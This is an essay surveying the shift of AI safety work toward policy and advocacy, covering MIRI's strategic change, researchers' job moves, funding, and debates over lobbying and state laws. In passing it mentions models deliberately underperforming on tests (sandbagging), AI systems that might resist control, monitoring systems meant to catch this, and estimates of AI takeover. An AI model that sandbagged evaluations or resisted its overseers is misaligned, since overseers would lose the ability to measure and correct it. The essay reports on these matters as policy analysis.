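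Stronger models may help explain the move into policy, but reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came too late to influence the first wave. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, after California's legislature had passed SB 1047. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published in May 2024, had also found governance research among the three research directions that most excited AI safety experts, along with interpretability and evaluations. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, early enough to influence the first wave of policy work.

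Reasoning models and the coding agents that followed could still explain later growth. Coefficient Giving cited rapid progress in capabilities, agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth among its reasons for speeding up its grants in 2026. It also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organizations to be ready for them. But its largest known grants that year went mostly to technical research, so expecting dangerous AI soon doesn't necessarily lead a funder toward policy.

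Money mostly followed people into policy. ARI, for example, had already started work when its income rose tenfold in 2024. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that its surge in donations came from a backlash against the industry's super PACs. If so, the money was more a result of the political fight than a cause of it. But a shortage of money can end policy work, as it did CAIP's in 2025.

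### MIRI's change of mission

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-documented case of an organization that left technical research for policy. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a new, more engineering-heavy research program in 2017, but by December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had concluded that the program had "largely failed".

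MIRI announced in January 2024 that it had changed its strategy during 2023. It now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. It would use public communication to support that aim, and would probably give research a lower priority than policy or communication.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The hope was new, but the pessimism largely predated ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had already called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021.

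In its January announcement, MIRI listed what had changed its mind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and many non-specialists reacted to it sensibly. At a Senate forum on AI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

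Public attention therefore seems to have triggered MIRI's decision, but an organization that still believed in its own research might have responded by hiring more researchers. Before any reasoning model existed, most of MIRI's researchers already expected powerful AI fairly soon. In a fall 2023 poll, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

New money can't explain MIRI's shift toward policy. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019 and was living on large gifts from 2020 and 2021, which left it enough in reserve to change its mission without first persuading its donors. When it asked for $6 million in December 2025, MIRI (2025) said it didn't know how many of its past funders would also support communications and governance. It received $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations,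 and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), more than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the unmatched money. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

MIRI mostly moved its existing budget into policy. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, within its 2019–2024 range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year. Its plan for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of its governance work came under "research", so a reader going by the budget lines could mistake it for technical research.

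By late 2025 about seven people at MIRI worked on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. A separate technical governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, studied how governments could monitor computing power, and took part in the working groups for the EU's code. MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research. Its goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide remained far more ambitious than that of most policy groups, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) still described its work as a campaign for a global halt.

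Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the January announcement, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She thought that regulators lacked good metrics and that solid technical evidence aimed at scientific advisers and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from influencing companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

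Her forecast has proved only partly right. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws within three years, but none comes close to the halt MIRI wanted. Her advice somewhat influenced MIRI, or at least matched what it did, since its governance team works on technical questions such as how to verify what a chip is used for.

### Other people who changed jobs

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2023. In a post for the institute, he wrote that all safety work was short of people, but technical work close to policy was "even more understaffed", particularly among senior researchers. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies.

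In 2026 Irving moved back to California for family reasons and started Resolution, the alignment organization that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. In *Reflections on AISI*, he described as "a bad take" his earlier belief that most of the technical research he cared about had to happen inside AI companies, so joining the government meant setting it aside. He now thinks independent organizations can do far more of it than he realized. He still thinks governments have a critical role, and recommends AISI to other researchers.

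David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, spent six months helping to set up the same institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He later founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to organize the public against the race to superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his time at Cambridge, he described AI as a global coordination challenge in which technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" role. His later work was less of a change than his job titles suggest, because he had gone into AI out of worry about its effects on society.

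In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he would do policy research and advocacy at a nonprofit. He wanted more independence, more freedom to publish and time for industry-wide problems. Brundage already worked on policy at OpenAI, so he changed employers more than fields, though he would still appear as a new arrival in a count of nonprofit governance staff.

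None of the three gave new funding as a reason. That is only weak evidence that funding didn't matter, because someone who took a policy job for the salary would be less likely to write an essay about it. Irving and Krueger also had an unusual opportunity, because a government was building a new institute and needed people with exactly their knowledge. A junior researcher choosing between two fellowships can't count on that.

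### The case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe argued in his 2025 series that advocacy is the central task in AI governance and that research only supports it. AI companies gain most of the benefit from releasing a model early but bear only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong. He thought experts already understood this problem well. Solving it takes political effort, so he wanted most governance staff to work on advocacy.

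He thought even a modest rule would help if it made a chief executive check with an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars, so advocates didn't need to wait for a perfect policy. He estimated that a strict set of rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. By comparison, he valued a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people at $1 trillion, counting each life as worth $1 million.

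The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 0.1% figure, which nobody has measured. If a law reduced the risk by a millionth of that, the benefit would be $1 million and the law would be a waste of money. Green-Lowe's argument works best for cheap measures such as audits, where even a very small reduction in risk would justify the cost.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made a similar case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He argued that companies neglect safety measures they already know about, and that officials won't require them until they understand the danger. SaferAI gave Anthropic, the highest-rated company, 35% for risk management. A company that adopted every good practice found at its competitors would have scored 59%.

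Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance for exact phrases and found that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risks. A reader then used an AI model to check the meaning of each submission and found that 7% raised concerns such as loss of control. Segerie accepted the correction, but when he reread the relevant submissions, he counted only about ten that discussed extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Even by the reader's count, 93% of the organizations that responded had not mentioned the problem that worries Segerie most.

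He cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 19% under a strong international agreement. His earlier figure under such an agreement was 7%. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and part of the reduction would come from technical work done in the extra time, so the estimates don't show that advocates contribute more than researchers.

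Segerie wanted at least as many advocates as researchers in US AI governance, and perhaps three times as many. Based on Green-Lowe's count, about 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the two groups equal. That is a small number, but not all of them would be good at advocacy.

Both writers had an interest in the conclusion, as Segerie acknowledged, because their organizations did the kind of work they wanted others to fund. They also agreed that some research is essential, and Green-Lowe told a reader that he had no complaints about technical AI safety research. His argument was only about the balance between governance researchers and advocates, so it can't justify moving an interpretability researcher into lobbying.

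### Could advocacy do harm?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, worries that governments will lock in bad rules if they hurry. The new state laws offer some support for this, since New York replaced its broader definition of a safety incident with California's narrower one.

But Governor Hochul could have vetoed the bill, so with less advocacy New York would probably have ended up with no rule. Illinois then went further than both states by requiring audits. States can copy each other's mistakes and still improve the rules, and so far there is more evidence of improvement than of permanent damage. A federal law that overrode the states would be much harder to correct.

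Advocacy could also tie AI safety to one political party. A reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that this had already happened: safety advocates worked with the Biden administration, its executive order on AI followed, and Republicans then opposed the whole idea. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weak and reversible. He blamed it on the decision to act without Congress, since an executive order can't have sponsors from both parties. He recommended endorsing only bipartisan bills, hiring staff from both parties, and giving each person about four hours of training in avoiding partisan language.

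The record since then is mixed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and by Segerie's count 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026. However, SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, and it is much easier for a politician to discuss a risk than to vote to regulate a company.

Broader alliances could make the problem worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that AI safety groups should take up common worries such as job loss and surveillance, which could lead people to worry about catastrophic risks. A reader replied that some of these alliances could turn AI safety into an openly partisan cause, and that the movement also had to appeal to the populist right in its own terms. The reader had a point, but the two approaches are compatible if different groups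 carry them out.

Some people would rather put off policy work until advocates are more skilled or the public is more worried. Green-Lowe answered that people learn politics by doing it, and that opponents are already lobbying. By his count, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI had a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Most of those lobbyists would have been employed even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety, because the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy.

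### Do the laws need better science first?

Some laws depend on methods that don't exist yet. The EU's code, for example, requires companies to guard against models deliberately underperforming on tests ("sandbagging"), but nobody can reliably detect this. If more lawyers and fewer researchers work on AI safety, regulators may end up enforcing promises that no one can check.

Irving's account of his work at the institute shows that the problem varies by risk. For misuse of AI to make biological weapons, companies mostly agreed on the threat and had safeguards in place, so the institute could try to break them. When it started research on keeping control of an AI system that might resist, no developer had defenses to test, so researchers had to simulate defenses and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. Alignment is harder still. A law could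 therefore require tested safeguards against misuse now, but nobody could comply with one that required proof of alignment.

Segerie replied that enforcing known practices is also a way to do research. Incident reports and outside tests would show whether current methods work, and companies have little reason to volunteer information that might get them restricted. This is a good argument for disclosure rules, which need little new science. It is a weaker argument for MIRI's proposed halt, because governments would need to know that other countries were complying, and MIRI's own governance team treats tamper-proof monitoring of chips as unfinished technical work.

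Technical researchers also supply much of the evidence that advocates use. Segerie shows one experiment on misaligned AI agents in all his presentations to policymakers. Irving wrote that the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. Segerie conceded that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed might have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than all civil society groups combined.

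But he also found that officials needed help interpreting the evidence. In his meetings with ministers' staff, officials became more interested in cyberattacks, but they often suspected Anthropic of exaggerating and rarely went on to think about loss of control. He had to explain which claims were inflated and why the trend was still real. The field needed people to run the tests and to explain them, and cutting either job too far would make the other less useful.

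A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* made the related point that the value of campaigns for more time still "bottoms out in technical research progress". A pause is useful only if somebody uses it to make AI safer, even if that takes decades. MIRI accepted a version of this in 2024, when it described policy as a way to buy the research field more time. Some of its leaders would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence first, then have the resulting smarter people work on alignment.

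### Leicht's criticism of the political strategy

In his 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht accepted that AI safety needed political money but thought the movement had put too much of it behind one strategy because it "lacks genuine breadth". He wrote that employees of AI companies were about to become very rich as their employers went public, and that many would want to spend money on AI policy. They would find only a handful of advocacy groups and super PACs able to use it, most of which thought alike.

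Safety groups bet that they would get a better federal law by waiting, so they fought early compromises. They also joined a broad alliance against preemption that included labor unions, child safety groups and populists from both parties. Most of these allies would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for rules on frontier AI.

Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given the government's AI testing center more money and authority. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran ads against Trahan that attacked the preemption of state laws and ignored the safety provisions. Leicht doubted that the draft would have passed anyway,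 but he was more worried that other politicians would conclude that proposing a compromise was dangerous.

He also thought that concentrated spending provoked opposition. When one network backs a candidate, the other has a reason to attack, and both can spend millions without changing the result. His example was the primary in New York's 12th district. He wanted many separate groups that could each appeal to a different kind of politician, even if they sometimes fought each other.

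Leicht fairly stated the case against his view, which is that Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation and can't win without labor, child safety groups and public opinion, so donors should unite behind the strategy that suits them. He replied that extra money achieves little once a race is expensive and hard-fought, and that donors should first get many more politicians to care about the issue.

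Neither ARI nor Public First appears to have published a direct answer to Leicht's essay. Eth had made the case for the electoral strategy before the essay appeared, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Eth argued that super PACs matter because they give politicians a reason to side with them, whether or not their advertisements persuade voters about AI. If only the industry has a super PAC, politicians are pressured from only one side. In an online exchange involving Levine, one participant rejected the idea that safety groups had provoked the industry by seeking influence, arguing that the industry's supporters would use any attack they thought would help them win. The exchange was not about Leicht, but it weakens his hope that a wider range of groups would attract fewer attacks.

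A reader of Transformer had nearly the opposite complaint, that Public First Action funded conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety and alienated people on the left by spending in divisive primaries. The network supported candidates from both parties, so it was broader than Leicht's description of the alliance suggests. But Leicht mainly objected to the range of policies on offer, and supporting Republicans doesn't by itself produce a policy that Republicans want to vote for.

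Events since then have strengthened the groups' case for waiting. Democrats won Congress, and by December the three main federal proposals, including one from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place. But none has passed, and a bill would still need several Republican votes in the Senate. Leicht's advice to develop arguments for different kinds of politicians is therefore at least as useful as it was before the election. He told ChinaTalk that many politicians would wait until after the midterms to settle their positions on AI, which would leave time to try more than one approach.

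### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several parts of the dispute are factual. Green-Lowe expects companies to adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after someone invents them, while Segerie thinks they leave cheap and well-known measures unused. Technical research can make AI safer without new laws if Green-Lowe is right, but if Segerie is right, companies often won't use the results until a regulator steps in. Outsiders could test this by listing published safety methods and checking which companies use them, although companies would have to disclose more than they do now.

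Evidence could also show whether meetings change officials' minds, whether weak laws lead to stronger ones, and whether Republicans who worry about AI in public also vote to regulate it. On the first question, Segerie cited research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. He concluded that advocates need to repeat themselves much more, but a skeptic could conclude that advocacy is an inefficient way to change minds.

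Other disagreements depend on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. A reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, because very few people had tried original approaches and scientific breakthroughs can come suddenly. That is a good reason to fund unusual research if dangerous AI is 15 years away, but not if it is two.

Legislation is slow too. Nearly 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, and most measures in the proposed federal SAFE AI Act would start only 18 months after it became law. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years should therefore prefer work that can help quickly, such as enforcing existing laws or improving safeguards at AI companies, over pushing for a new bill or starting a new research field.

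Whether people were right to move into policy depends on more than how soon AI will become dangerous. MIRI and Coefficient Giving both take seriously the possibility that this will happen within years, but MIRI gave up most of its alignment research while Coefficient Giving put $160 million into Irving's. They disagree mostly about whether such research can succeed in time. Segerie and Ball disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50%, as Segerie's argument supposes, will accept a clumsy law to reduce that chance, while someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely has good reason to wait for a better law.
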